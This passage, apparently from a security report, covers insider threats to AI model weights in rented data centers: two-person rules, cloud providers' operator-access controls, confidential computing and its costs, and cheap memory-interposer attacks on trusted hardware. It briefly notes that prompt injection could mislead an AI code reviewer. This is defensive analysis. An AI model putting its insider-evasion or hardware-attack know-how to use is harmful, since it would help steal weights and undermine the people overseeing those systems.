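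Reducing the number of visits is safer. If a field engineer repaired two servers on each trip, the same 50 jobs would take 25 trips, and the site would save more than six hours a day in meeting visitors and completing records. Cleared technicians could also remove a faulty server's drives, take the server out of the hall and hand it to the field engineer at a repair bench. The bench still needs supervision, but the engineer never gets near a running machine. A leaking coolant pipe or a faulty power switch would still have to be repaired in place.

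The provider can also put regular contractors through full screening so that they no longer need an escort. This makes sense for someone who comes every day, but it replaces direct supervision with a background check that can't detect whether the person's intentions change later. For less urgent repairs, waiting for an escort often costs less. If ten of the 50 visits each wait a day for an escort, and each concerns a different server with eight GPUs, about 80 GPUs sit idle at any time, or less than 0.1% of the cluster.

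In an emergency, such as a cooling line bursting at night, the site should let the repair crew in at once, even if only one escort is available for six people. Afterward, it should treat every machine within the crew's reach as if someone had opened it, and check the drives, seals and firmware before the lab puts its keys back.

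## Two-person rules and second approvals

Unlike escorting, a two-person rule applies to people the provider has cleared. It keeps any of them from completing a sensitive act alone. It works even if the provider doesn't know which administrator is dishonest, as long as that administrator's partner is honest and paying attention.

### Presence, approval and split secrets

A two-person rule in a data hall requires two authorized people to enter together and keep each other's work in sight. A technician then can't open a rack unobserved, but an administrator who logs in from home can still work alone.

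For remote work, software can hold a command until a second person approves it. If an engineer asks to copy a storage volume, for example, the approver sees the exact command, the volume and the reason before deciding. This limits both a dishonest engineer and an outsider with one stolen login. However, whoever administers the approval software may be able to add a false approver, so changes to that software also need approval from two people. Someone with two logins might also be able to approve their own request, and the Clorox caller allegedly obtained two employees' logins.

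A lab can also split a secret, such as the key to its encrypted weights, so that neither holder can use it alone. Cutting a password in half is a poor way to do this, because each half makes the rest easier to guess. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The lab picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

*y* = 7 + 3*x*

One custodian gets the point (1, 10), another gets (2, 13) and a third gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One custodian alone learns nothing about where the line crosses, because a line through one point can meet the axis at any number. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

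Splitting a key protects it until two custodians combine their shares. After that, some computer holds the whole key, and an administrator who can read that computer's memory can copy the key without either custodian's help.

### Nuclear weapons and the Navy's keys

The two-person rule is older than cloud computing. "We've had a two-man rule ever since we had nuclear weapons," the former intelligence official Dale Meyerrose says in Big Think's *Pity The Honest System Administrator*. In an American missile launch center, two officers have to turn separate keys at the same time, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both. Under the U.S. military's definition, each person must also be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task. Many of Microsoft's digital escorts would not have met this requirement, because they couldn't follow the commands they pasted.

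Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* cites the case of John Walker, a Navy warrant officer who sold encryption keys to the Soviet Union. The Navy later put such keys under two-person control. But Walker, whom the FBI arrested in 1985, had also recruited his brother, his son and a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who kept supplying keys after Walker left the Navy. Two-person control would have made Whitworth's work harder, but a spy could still try to recruit the second person, as Walker recruited Whitworth.

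### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, copied classified and sensitive documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) between August 2012 and May 2013. The Department of Defense Inspector General put the number at about 1.5 million. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, testified in June 2013 that about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors, had similar access, according to The Washington Times (2013). Alexander thought too many people had access, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013).

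Early accounts of Alexander's remedy differ. Sampson's *This is how the NSA plans to stop the next PRISM leak* describes a rule for copying data to portable devices, similar to one the military adopted after the WikiLeaks disclosures. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* describes a broader rule requiring two people of comparable authority and experience to be present before anyone opened highly sensitive data. Requiring comparable authority is sensible because a junior partner may not dare to stop a senior one. Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) reports that a few days later Alexander spoke of a second check on each attempt to reach sensitive information. It objects that the rule would make whistleblowing harder.

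In a later statement that Schneier quotes, Alexander said the agency had adopted the rule, locked its server rooms and begun requiring two people to be present for entry. He said it had about 15,000 sites to fix and would need time.

In 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had planned after the leak. Two were working as intended, but the agency had still only partly implemented the two-person rule in its data centers and machine rooms. At three of the four sites they visited, auditors saw unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment. Even if two people enter a room together, unlocked racks allow one of them to reach a server while the other is busy in the next aisle.

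FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA cut the number of its system administrators. The audit confirms that the agency took privileged access away from some users and made them reapply, but officials couldn't document how many privileged users there had been before, and the number rose steadily afterward. The agency therefore hadn't clearly fixed the problem that Alexander had identified.

The auditors also found that the NSA had reported some measures as complete when it had only partly carried them out. They wrote that a senior NSA technology official described the agency as "more concerned with taking an action than assessing specific risks". The NSA replied that it had acted urgently, that its layered defenses had significantly reduced the danger, and that no single measure could remove it.

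Two years later, the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2018) listed poor implementation of two-person access to data centers and equipment rooms among its significant outstanding findings. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) repeated the finding almost word for word, nine years after Alexander announced the rule. Neither report gives the number of sites that fell short, and none of these documents shows whether the rule ever stopped a theft. They do show that an intelligence agency struggled to apply the rule even with cleared staff, armed guards and direct orders from the top. A commercial provider may have fewer sites, but it also has less power over its staff, so a lab shouldn't treat a written two-person policy as evidence that staff follow it.

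### What NIST and the SL5 draft require

NIST's control AC-3(2), dual authorization, requires a second person to approve whichever privileged commands the organization selects. A provider that selected only the deletion of customer accounts could claim to follow AC-3(2) while still letting one engineer push new firmware to every server. A hosted cluster should require a second approval for at least firmware updates, copies of storage volumes that hold weights, and changes to key permissions or the list of approvers.

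NIST also advises organizations to consider rotating approvers to reduce the risk of collusion, and to consider what happens when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further for model weights. It directs labs to focus on commands that involve protected models or their keys, and requires at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in any operation on the weights. The lab has to enforce this technically, with split secrets or an approval system. A manager's instruction to check with a colleague isn't enough. Thiergart and colleagues see the measure partly as a way to make up for the limits of private screening.

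The draft requires two authorized people to be in a Red Zone at all times, which can stop a technician from removing a drive. Dual authorization can also stop an engineer who is working remotely from copying the same data.

The dual-authorization guidance doesn't specify who must employ the two people. If both work for the provider, the rule protects the lab against one dishonest administrator, but not if the provider's managers, perhaps under government orders, tell both to cooperate. Requiring one person from the lab and one from the provider would help with both problems. Some cloud companies offer a version of this, in which the customer approves the provider's access.

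### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one of the few detailed two-person controls that a lab has published. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

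Anthropic's control covers "any employee", which in context means its own staff. Anthropic requires "equivalent security controls" from outside partners that host its models, and lists several, including code review by more than one person, protections against insiders and approval of access for model deployments. A provider could meet those requirements with a two-person rule for its own administrators, but the list doesn't explicitly require a second approval before a hypervisor or storage administrator can access the weights. A lab that wants such a rule should state it explicitly in the contract.

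Anthropic's Level 3 standard does not cover insiders who already have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. A second approval may still stop some of them, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will.

### The arithmetic of collusion

A two-person rule fails if both people are dishonest. Suppose 200 people have privileged access and two of them are malicious. If everyone works alone, one job in 100 goes to a malicious person. If the provider instead pairs people at random for every job, the chance that a given pair consists of the two malicious people is

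2/200 × 1/199 = 2/(200 × 199), or about 1 in 20,000

At 30 hands-on repairs a day, a site reaches 10,000 jobs in about 11 months. If everyone works alone, the two malicious workers would do about 100 of those jobs. With random pairs, the expected number of jobs they do together is 0.5, a reduction of about 200-fold, but the chance that they work together at least once is still about 40%. Even then, they might not recognize each other as malicious if one sells customer data and the other works for a foreign state.

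The result depends heavily on the number of malicious people. If there are *m* of them, the chance that both people in a pair are malicious is *m*(*m* − 1)/(200 × 199). Having four malicious people instead of two would raise that chance sixfold, to about 1 in 3,300, or about three expected pairs in 10,000 jobs.

It is even more sensitive to how the provider forms the pairs.

| How the provider forms pairs | Chance that a given pairing joins the two malicious people |
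| --- | --- |
| At random from all 200 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| At random within a crew of six that includes both | 1 in 15 |
| At random within a crew of three that includes both | 1 in 3 |
| By letting people choose their partners | Close to certain whenever the two want it |

Most workplaces fall in the lower half of the table, because friends ask for the same shifts and engineers in a hurry send approval requests to the colleague who approves fastest. Software can easily assign approvers at random, but random pairing is harder in a data hall, where both technicians have to be on site at the same time and know the same equipment.

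The calculation also assumes that nobody becomes malicious by talking to a colleague. At TaskUs, one agent allegedly helped recruit team leaders and managers, the kind of people who might be second approvers elsewhere. Suppose a malicious worker sounds out partners one at a time. Each has a 2% chance of agreeing and a 30% chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise says nothing. If the worker keeps asking, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is

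0.02/(0.02 + 0.30), or about 6%

If only 5% would report the approach, the chance rises to about 29%. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the rule depends on staff reporting approaches. Rotation stops two friends from working together every night, but it also gives a recruiter more possible partners. A provider that rotates its staff should therefore make reporting easy, and shouldn't punish someone who reports an approach that turns out to be a joke.

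### Habitual approval

An honest partner can also fail by approving without looking. In the best-known nuclear example, in August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a bomber, believing the missiles were unarmed. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed that the warheads were missing. Air Force rules required different people to check the missiles at several points, but crews skipped some checks and did others badly. This was an accident. An insider who knew which checks colleagues usually skipped would have had an even better chance of getting past them.

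Careful reviewers miss things as well. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application that had seven known flaws, and none of them found all seven. These reviewers knew they were looking for flaws, unlike someone who approves routine maintenance and expects to find nothing wrong.

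Approvers are likely to check requests less carefully when there are many of them. An approver who handles 50 requests a day sees about 12,500 in a working year and may never see a malicious one in their career. At two minutes each, the requests also take up an hour and 40 minutes of every working day. The provider can reduce the number by letting staff do routine work, such as restarting a failed server, without a second approval, and requiring one only for actions that could expose model weights or change many machines at once.

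The provider can also test its approvers by adding false requests to the real ones that any attentive person should refuse. If it adds 50 a year and an approver accepts 20 of them, the second approval gives the lab much less protection than the policy implies. The test software has to block the false requests from running even if the approver accepts them.

AI could do some of the reviewing. In 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, while requiring additional reviews for some other changes. This may leave people with more attention for dangerous changes. Counting an AI reviewer as the second person would be riskier, because prompt injection could mislead it.

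### Emergencies and night shifts

During an outage, the second person may be asleep, in transit or locked out by the same fault. Providers often create an emergency override that lets one person act alone in these cases. An insider can abuse the override by waiting for a real emergency or causing one.

Whether one person can override a two-person rule in an emergency should depend on what the act could do. One person should always be able to cut the power in a fire or shut off a leaking coolant pipe, because a delay could injure someone. That person could misuse the same control to stop the cluster, but the lab would notice at once. Releasing a decryption key is riskier because the lab can't undo a theft of weights. The lab can avoid needing an override for the key by giving shares of it to five people, any two of whom can release it. If each of the five has an independent 80% chance of answering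 a call at night, the chance of reaching at least two is over 99%.

For acts in between, such as installing a firmware fix during an outage, an override may be reasonable if it expires quickly, alerts the lab at once and triggers a review by someone who wasn't on the shift. The number of overrides is worth tracking because a dishonest administrator could hide misuse among them. If 2% of 12,500 requests a year used an override, that would be 250 overrides a year. Exceptions can pile up even in a careful organization, and in May 2025 Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining work.

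Night shifts are the hardest to staff. Keeping two people in one protected area around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or 8.4 full-time jobs, and probably ten after allowing for holidays and illness. A small colocation site may have only two or three technicians on at night. If one of the pair leaves to answer an alarm in another hall, the site breaks the rule. The same few people also work together so often that pairing them at random adds little protection.

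Someone at a site in another time zone can approve commands, but hands-on work needs both people in the room. A small site can lock the hall at night and leave ordinary repairs until morning, which should leave only a few servers idle. This would also satisfy the SL5 draft if "at all times" means whenever someone is in the room. If it means every hour of the day, the site needs ten people.

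## Limiting or removing operators' ability to log in

Requiring a second approval makes it harder for an administrator to misuse a login, but the login still exists. A provider can also limit how long the login works, make it depend on the customer's consent, or build machines that nobody can log in to. The table orders these designs by how much access they take away from operators (the provider's engineers and support staff who run the machines).

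| Design | When an operator can log in | What a dishonest operator still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing administrator accounts | At any time | Nothing more |
| Just-in-time access | For one task and a short period | A believable reason and sometimes a manager's approval |
| Customer approval | When the customer agrees, with exceptions for emergencies | A reason that also convinces the customer, or an emergency |
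| Changes only through reviewed automation | Rarely, through logged emergency access | A reviewer who misses a harmful change, or an emergency |
| No interactive login | Never | A way to change the machine's software, or physical access |

### Temporary access and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox

Suppose 50 engineers hold permanent administrator rights over a cluster. A thief could use a stolen login at any hour, so the provider is exposed for 438,000 login-hours a year (50 × 8,760). If the engineers instead make 300 requests a year between them for just-in-time access, each lasting two hours, the exposure falls to 600 login-hours. A login like the one Roque sold in Brazil would then give a thief little access until someone granted a request, and leftover access like Ramesh's at Cisco would probably have expired. Just-in-time access protects less against a dishonest engineer on duty, who can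 wait for a real fault and request access to fix it.

Microsoft combines just-in-time access with customer approval in Customer Lockbox, a feature of its Azure cloud. A support engineer first tries standard tools that don't need special rights and, if they fail, requests higher permissions. Software then checks how much the request covers and how the engineer logged in, and may pass the request to a Microsoft manager. If the job needs direct access to customer data, the customer gets an email and has four days to approve or refuse. If nobody answers, the engineer gets no access. Approved access ends automatically when the time set for the job runs out, according to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*.

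The customer can read the support ticket but approves a period of access, apparently not each command, so an engineer could also use that period for purposes unrelated to the ticket. The customer's approvers must hold the right role before Microsoft starts processing the request. A lab that gives its staff such roles only temporarily could have nobody on duty who can approve or reject it.

Microsoft doesn't ask for the customer's approval in an emergency, such as a major outage or a security incident. It also doesn't ask when an engineer comes across customer data by accident, for example while recording network traffic to find a fault, or when a government demands data.

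Microsoft runs the software that determines whether a request needs the customer's approval. Customers can see a log of the requests they received, and Microsoft cites outside audits of its internal controls. Neither the log nor the audits would necessarily reveal access that never triggered a request. Changing a hypervisor or a server's firmware may not count as access to customer data, even if it makes such access possible later.

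Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026) counted 42 Azure services that supported these requests in June 2026. Microsoft's list includes virtual machines, storage and its OpenAI service, but has no separate entry for accelerator servers. A GPU server that a lab rents as a virtual machine should be covered. A lab that rents whole servers would need to ask Microsoft whether they are covered.

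### Google's second approver and automated changes

Google offers a similar feature, Access Approval, on top of stricter rules for its own staff. According to Google Cloud (2025), employees have no access to customer data by default and need a trusted device, a physical security key, a valid reason such as a ticket number, and another person's approval to get it. During an outage, engineers can reach the data without the customer's approval, but they still can't bypass the list of people allowed to use that resource.

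A customer who wants a firmer limit can keep the encryption keys outside Google. With Key Access Justifications, the customer sees a reason each time someone uses a key, and must approve before Google's staff can decrypt stored data. This protects saved checkpoints better than running jobs.

Google has also tried to stop its engineers from changing live systems by hand, through a project called Zero Touch Prod. Every change must come from automation, pass a software check in advance, or go through emergency access that leaves an audit trail. For risky commands, engineers use a "safe proxy", a program between them and the machine. If an engineer asks for a restart, the proxy checks the request, obtains any required approval and runs the command itself. It can also limit how fast an engineer restarts machines, so one person can't quickly stop a whole cluster.

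Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, gave two reasons for the project: an engineer trying to shut down an idle cluster might mistype its name and shut down a busy one, and an engineer who knows the systems well might do so deliberately. Mistakes are presumably far more common, which may make the effort easier to justify to managers who think sabotage is unlikely. The approach takes considerable work, since Google says it requires extensive automation, new safe interfaces and dependable systems for approval by several people.

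An engineer who can't log in might still write a program that reads the data and sends it elsewhere. Google therefore uses Binary Authorization for Borg (Borg is its cluster management system), which checks that someone has reviewed and approved software before it runs. This check has the same weaknesses as any second approval. Google also controls the checking software, although a central security team monitors exceptions.

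Customers can see logs of many accesses, and outside auditors examine the controls, but a lab can't inspect the software that enforces them. Google Cloud describes the controls as infrastructure-wide, which should include accelerator servers. But Access Approval works only with certain services, so a lab should check that it covers every service holding the lab's weights.

Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* describes automation, safe proxies and audited emergency access as the goal for routine maintenance. This design still allows people to log in during an emergency.

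### AWS Nitro and the review of its claims

Amazon Web Services (AWS) says no person or system can log in to the servers behind its rented machines or read a customer's memory on them. These servers use its Nitro System, which moves storage, networking and overall control onto separate cards that AWS designs, and leaves a very small hypervisor on the main processor. For maintenance, operators send a limited set of commands through an interface that records each one.

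The servers don't contact the management systems on their own. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes one protected program that listens for commands, checks that they are validly formed, carries them out and returns the result. An operator can therefore request actions the designers planned for, but can't open a session to run other commands.

In late 2022 AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design of its Nitro System. The review examined seven claims, including that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative command can reach customer content, and that no employee can put code directly onto a host. Redford and Kuan (2023) endorsed all seven in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the review. They also reported that the design has no emergency procedure for bypassing its protections. Operators' permissions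 expire quickly, and quotas limit how many machines each operator can affect. A malicious operator could cause disruption, but on the scale of a small hardware failure.

Redford and Kuan's review confirms less of what AWS claims than Liguori suggested in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. They relied on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS documents, and did no practical testing. They didn't assess the hypervisor, the cards, their firmware or physical security, and said they couldn't vouch that AWS had built the system as designed. The review is good evidence that AWS designed the system without operator logins, but it is weak evidence about whether a software flaw lets someone in anyway.

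AWS can still change the software. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* says dedicated engineering teams maintain the cards' firmware and can update it while customers' machines run, with almost no noticeable effect. Servers accept only signed updates, and Redford and Kuan concluded that neither an operator nor a Nitro developer could slip in unauthorized functions. But they gave no assurance about later policy changes, including any forced on AWS. The absence of an operator login would not by itself protect the lab if a government ordered AWS to add a way in.

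Since the review, AWS has added stronger evidence about one part of the system. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes the hypervisor component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. AWS proved mathematically that this component keeps each virtual machine's data private, assuming the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, are correct. The proof covers the commands for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proof. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 330,000 lines.

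The new component launched on servers with Graviton5, a general-purpose AWS processor, so a lab shouldn't assume that it protects accelerator servers. Wilson says the older restrictions on operators do cover AI accelerators, and that AWS has written them into its service terms. A customer can also use attestation to check the software on the machine it rents. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how to build a machine image that shuts out even the customer's own administrators. The lab still relies on AWS for the hardware and the layers beneath that image.

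### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple went further in letting outsiders check its software. Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that its servers have no remote shell, the usual tool for typing commands into a distant machine, and no general-purpose logging. Reliability engineers get only a small set of measurements and logs that Apple specified and reviewed in advance, and they can't override these restrictions even during an outage.

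Apple decides which software the servers run, so it could change the limits in a new release, but it would have trouble doing so secretly. Apple records a fingerprint of every release in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed, and users' devices won't send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days, so a harmful one could run for some time before outsiders could examine it. It also gives researchers some source code and a simulated server. SecurityWeek reports that Apple offers rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

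The hardware checks begin at the factory, where Apple takes detailed images of each server's parts, then seals the case and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches a data center, several Apple teams compare records from independent sources while an outside observer watches. The server must pass this check before it receives the certificate that users' devices look for. These checks are also useful in rented buildings. In an audit report on how it prepares the servers, Apple (2026) names the landlords Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC as suppliers of physical security.

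Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might still extract data from a running server, so it tries to make such an attack useless for spying on a chosen person. An outside company relays each request to hide the user's internet address, the software that distributes requests isn't given the sender's identity, and only a few servers can decrypt any one request. An attacker who took over one server would get only a small, random share of requests.

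Apple's design is a good defense for users' data but does little to protect model weights. An attacker who wants the weights doesn't need to reach a particular server, because any server running the model must hold at least some of them. Apple's promises concern users' data, so a lab that copied the design would need a separate defense for its weights.

The original system ran only on Apple's own chips, so it showed little about GPU clusters. In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centers and Nvidia's GPUs. Apple's position here is roughly that of a lab using Google as its provider. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps complete control of the software and that its devices will trust only releases Apple has approved. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in the system. For parts that could leak user data, the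 evidence about which software is running must rest on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so that one dishonest vendor can't fake it alone.

*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that the system uses Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and that the two companies built open-source host software for it. The system may be the closest existing precedent for a lab that wants to rent accelerators without trusting the provider's administrators. But Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview. Apple's models also build on Google's Gemini technology, so Apple probably worries less about Google copying them than an independent lab would.

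### A hung storage controller during a training run

A storage controller is a computer that manages a set of drives and handles other machines' requests to read or write files. If one stops responding at 3 a.m. while 100,000 GPUs are training a model, training can continue until the GPUs next need to read data or save a checkpoint, and then it stalls.

| Recovery step | Engineer with standing access | No-login automation |
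| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the fault | Logs in and reads the controller's logs and memory | Monitoring software reports missed replies and preset error codes |
| Restore storage | Stops the stuck program by hand | Software cuts off the controller and gives its drives to a standby |
| Restart the controller | Types the command and can choose what software starts | The controller starts only signed software |
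| Check the latest checkpoint | Opens the file | A program compares the file's checksum, a number calculated from its contents, with a stored value |
| Resume training | Tells the lab that storage is ready | Software tells the lab that storage is ready |
| Exposure during the repair | Can read, copy, change or delete any unencrypted checkpoint on the drives | Can see error codes and request restarts, but can't open files |

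If the engineer takes half an hour, that is enough time to steal a model. Two terabytes take about 27 minutes to copy at ten gigabits per second, and storage systems in AI clusters are often faster. Heavy traffic from a recovering storage controller might not look suspicious.

Customer approval gives little protection in this case, because Microsoft and Google make exceptions for outages. The lab should ask its provider what counts as an emergency, who declares it and how soon the lab will be told.

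Automation can handle a fault it recognizes faster than a person can, but a new fault is likely to take longer because nobody can log in to investigate. AWS acknowledges that its operators can't investigate some rare problems on the affected server, so they have to work with the customer to reproduce them on separate test hardware.

Replacing engineers' standing access with automation could lengthen outages, and a rough calculation gives the possible cost. Suppose storage hangs ten times a year on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, idling all of them until it is fixed. An engineer with standing access fixes nine of the faults in 30 minutes each and the tenth in two hours, for a total of 6.5 hours. Automation fixes the nine in ten minutes each, but the tenth takes 12 hours, for a total of 13.5. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the extra seven hours cost $2.1 million a year. These figures are guesses.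 A lab that spends billions on a cluster might reasonably accept such a cost to keep engineers from seeing its weights, but a lab in a close race with a rival might not.

Encryption is a cheaper option for storage. If the lab encrypts its checkpoints and doesn't give the provider the key, an engineer can log in and fix the controller without being able to read the weights. The lab also needs a second copy that the same engineer can't delete. The provider can then limit the no-login design to the servers that hold decrypted weights.

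### RAND's secure inference data centers

A data center that can tolerate delay needs emergency access less. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers for inference (running a trained model to answer requests) that are designed from the start to protect models at Security Level 5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction. An engineer can't open an ordinary remote login across a single diode because the login needs traffic both ways. For the most critical components, RAND calls for mathematical proof that they behave as intended.

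The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits make it unsuitable for many other uses. It isn't meant for training. It would also work poorly for a public chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks, or for an AI agent that has to browse the web and use outside services.

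*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a design with similar limits. It omits every step and feature the data center could do without, and calls for intermittent service, custom equipment, no networking and as few people on site as possible. Comer and Young think adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". Under their design, a hung storage controller could wait for a scheduled visit if its users had agreed to such delays in advance.

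RAND says builders could use proven technology today, but it is still asking for detailed designs and prototypes. Most labs also need somewhere to train, and the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows training on a network with no connection to outside networks. Machines with direct access to the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building, and run only signed code that has passed testing.

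Requiring a lab to test and sign each code release could slow research considerably. ByteDance made roughly 100 deliberate stops a day across the company to change code or data. If even a quarter of those stops involved new code, a similar lab would have to test and sign about 25 releases a day. It could automate much of the testing, but whoever controlled the signing system could then put code on every machine that holds the weights.

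## Encrypting the workload against the host, and the limits set by physical access

Even if nobody can log in to a server, it still runs software that the provider installed, and the lab has to trust that software. Confidential computing removes most of the need for this trust, because the processor encrypts the memory of the lab's virtual machine with a key that the host's software never holds. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX, and Nvidia has a matching mode for its GPUs.

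### From startup to a running model

Suppose a lab rents a virtual machine with eight GPUs and wants to run a model without letting the provider read the weights. The lab has uploaded the weights as an encrypted file and runs its own key service elsewhere.

When the provider's hypervisor loads the lab's machine image, a protected part of the processor measures it by calculating a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. On AMD chips, a small separate processor does this and also creates a new memory encryption key for each virtual machine. The fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on the technology, that the hardware will accurately measure an image with a backdoor in it, so the lab has to build and check the image itself.

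The virtual machine then requests an attestation report from the processor, which contains the fingerprint and a signature. The signing key derives from fuses that AMD sets when it makes the chip, and the lab can check the signature with AMD's certificates. Each GPU produces its own report confirming that it is in confidential mode. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential clusters, combines the reports and treats the processor as the "trust anchor", so a GPU's report is useful only if the processor's report is genuine.

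The lab's key service compares the reports with the values it expects. If they match, it sends the decryption key for the weights, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its own memory. A hypervisor administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data. The weights then travel to the GPUs over an encrypted link. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the traffic between GPUs in the same server is encrypted too, and each GPU blocks the host's software from reading its memory.

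| Step | Provider staff it shuts out | What they can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boot measurement | Imaging staff and BMC administrators who alter or replace the lab's software | Start the altered software, but without the key |
| Attestation | Anyone who passes off an unprotected machine as a protected one | Choose which genuine machine the lab gets |
| Key release | Storage administrators and technicians who handle drives | Delete or damage the encrypted files |
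| Decryption in protected memory | Hypervisor administrators, and reliability engineers or support agents with host access | Observe timing, or pause or stop the virtual machine |
| Encrypted links | Technicians who tap the connections to or between GPUs | Disconnect them |

None of these steps keeps the model running, since the provider can still cut the power or refuse to start the virtual machine.

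### What the protection costs on Blackwell GPUs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with and without confidential computing. They used one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Measured cost |
| --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), four GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% less output |
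| The same model and answer length, eight GPUs | About 3% less output |
| The same model, eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% less output |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one GPU, patched software | Typically about 1% less output, 6.5% at worst |
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, standard software | 34–39% less output |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, eight GPUs | Each step takes 13% longer |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, eight GPUs | Each step takes 11% longer |

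The GPUs calculate almost as fast as before. The delay comes from encrypting what passes between them and the processor, or from one GPU to another. Each instruction the processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the serving software sent about 185 instructions for each step of an answer:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The step took only 4.5 milliseconds without protection, so the added delay made it about 50% longer. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay.

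A lab that rents 8,000 GPUs at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier pays about $210 million a year. Losing 3% of the output would waste about $6 million of that, and losing 35% about $74 million. The cost of confidential computing for serving a model therefore depends heavily on whether the lab has suitable software.

The training figures are less useful for a large cluster because they come from a single server. Nvidia's confidential mode blocks the direct transfers between GPUs and network cards that training clusters rely on, so data going to another server has to pass through the processors' memory. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the delay this causes, which could slow a job on 100,000 GPUs by far more than 13%. A new standard, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly, but the hardware and driver support was not yet available on the system they tested.

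Loading a model is also slower with encryption. At the measured speeds, copying 150 gigabytes to one GPU takes about 43 seconds instead of three, though this happens only when the model starts. Engineers also lose some of their tools for diagnosing a slow GPU, because those tools could leak protected data.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in low figures, but they say Nvidia has also reported single-digit performance overhead. They measured only performance and assumed the security worked.

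### Where the trust boundary lies

In AMD's design, the trusted area ends at the edge of the processor chip. The memory modules, their wiring, attached devices and all of the host's software are outside it. Asad and colleagues list administrators with full control of the hypervisor as untrusted under this design. Technicians who handle hardware that isn't running are also untrusted.

The lab still has to trust AMD's chips and firmware, as well as its own code. It also has to trust whoever houses the server not to attack the hardware while it runs. In a cloud, the same company usually houses the server and runs the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues say explicitly that the design trusts this company to house the server but not to run the hypervisor.

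A technician who pulls a memory module out of a switched-off server gets only encrypted data, but one who attaches a device to a running server's memory may be able to defeat the encryption. This distinction is hard to maintain during repairs, because a technician can fit the device while the server is off and leave, and the device can start working when the server comes back into service.

### Battering RAM and TEE.fail

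In 2025, two research teams each built a cheap interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) used about $10 of equipment to make two memory addresses lead to the same place, which broke AMD's attestation. Intel and AMD responded with a check when the server starts. The Battering RAM team, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, tested whether this had fixed the weakness. Their interposer can behave normally during the check and redirect memory requests later. It cost less than €50 and extracted sensitive data from protected memory. KU Leuven says the flaw is in the hardware's design and that the attack leaves no trace.

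In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out a physical attack on newer servers for under $1,000 using second-hand parts, a sum a hobbyist could afford. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000.

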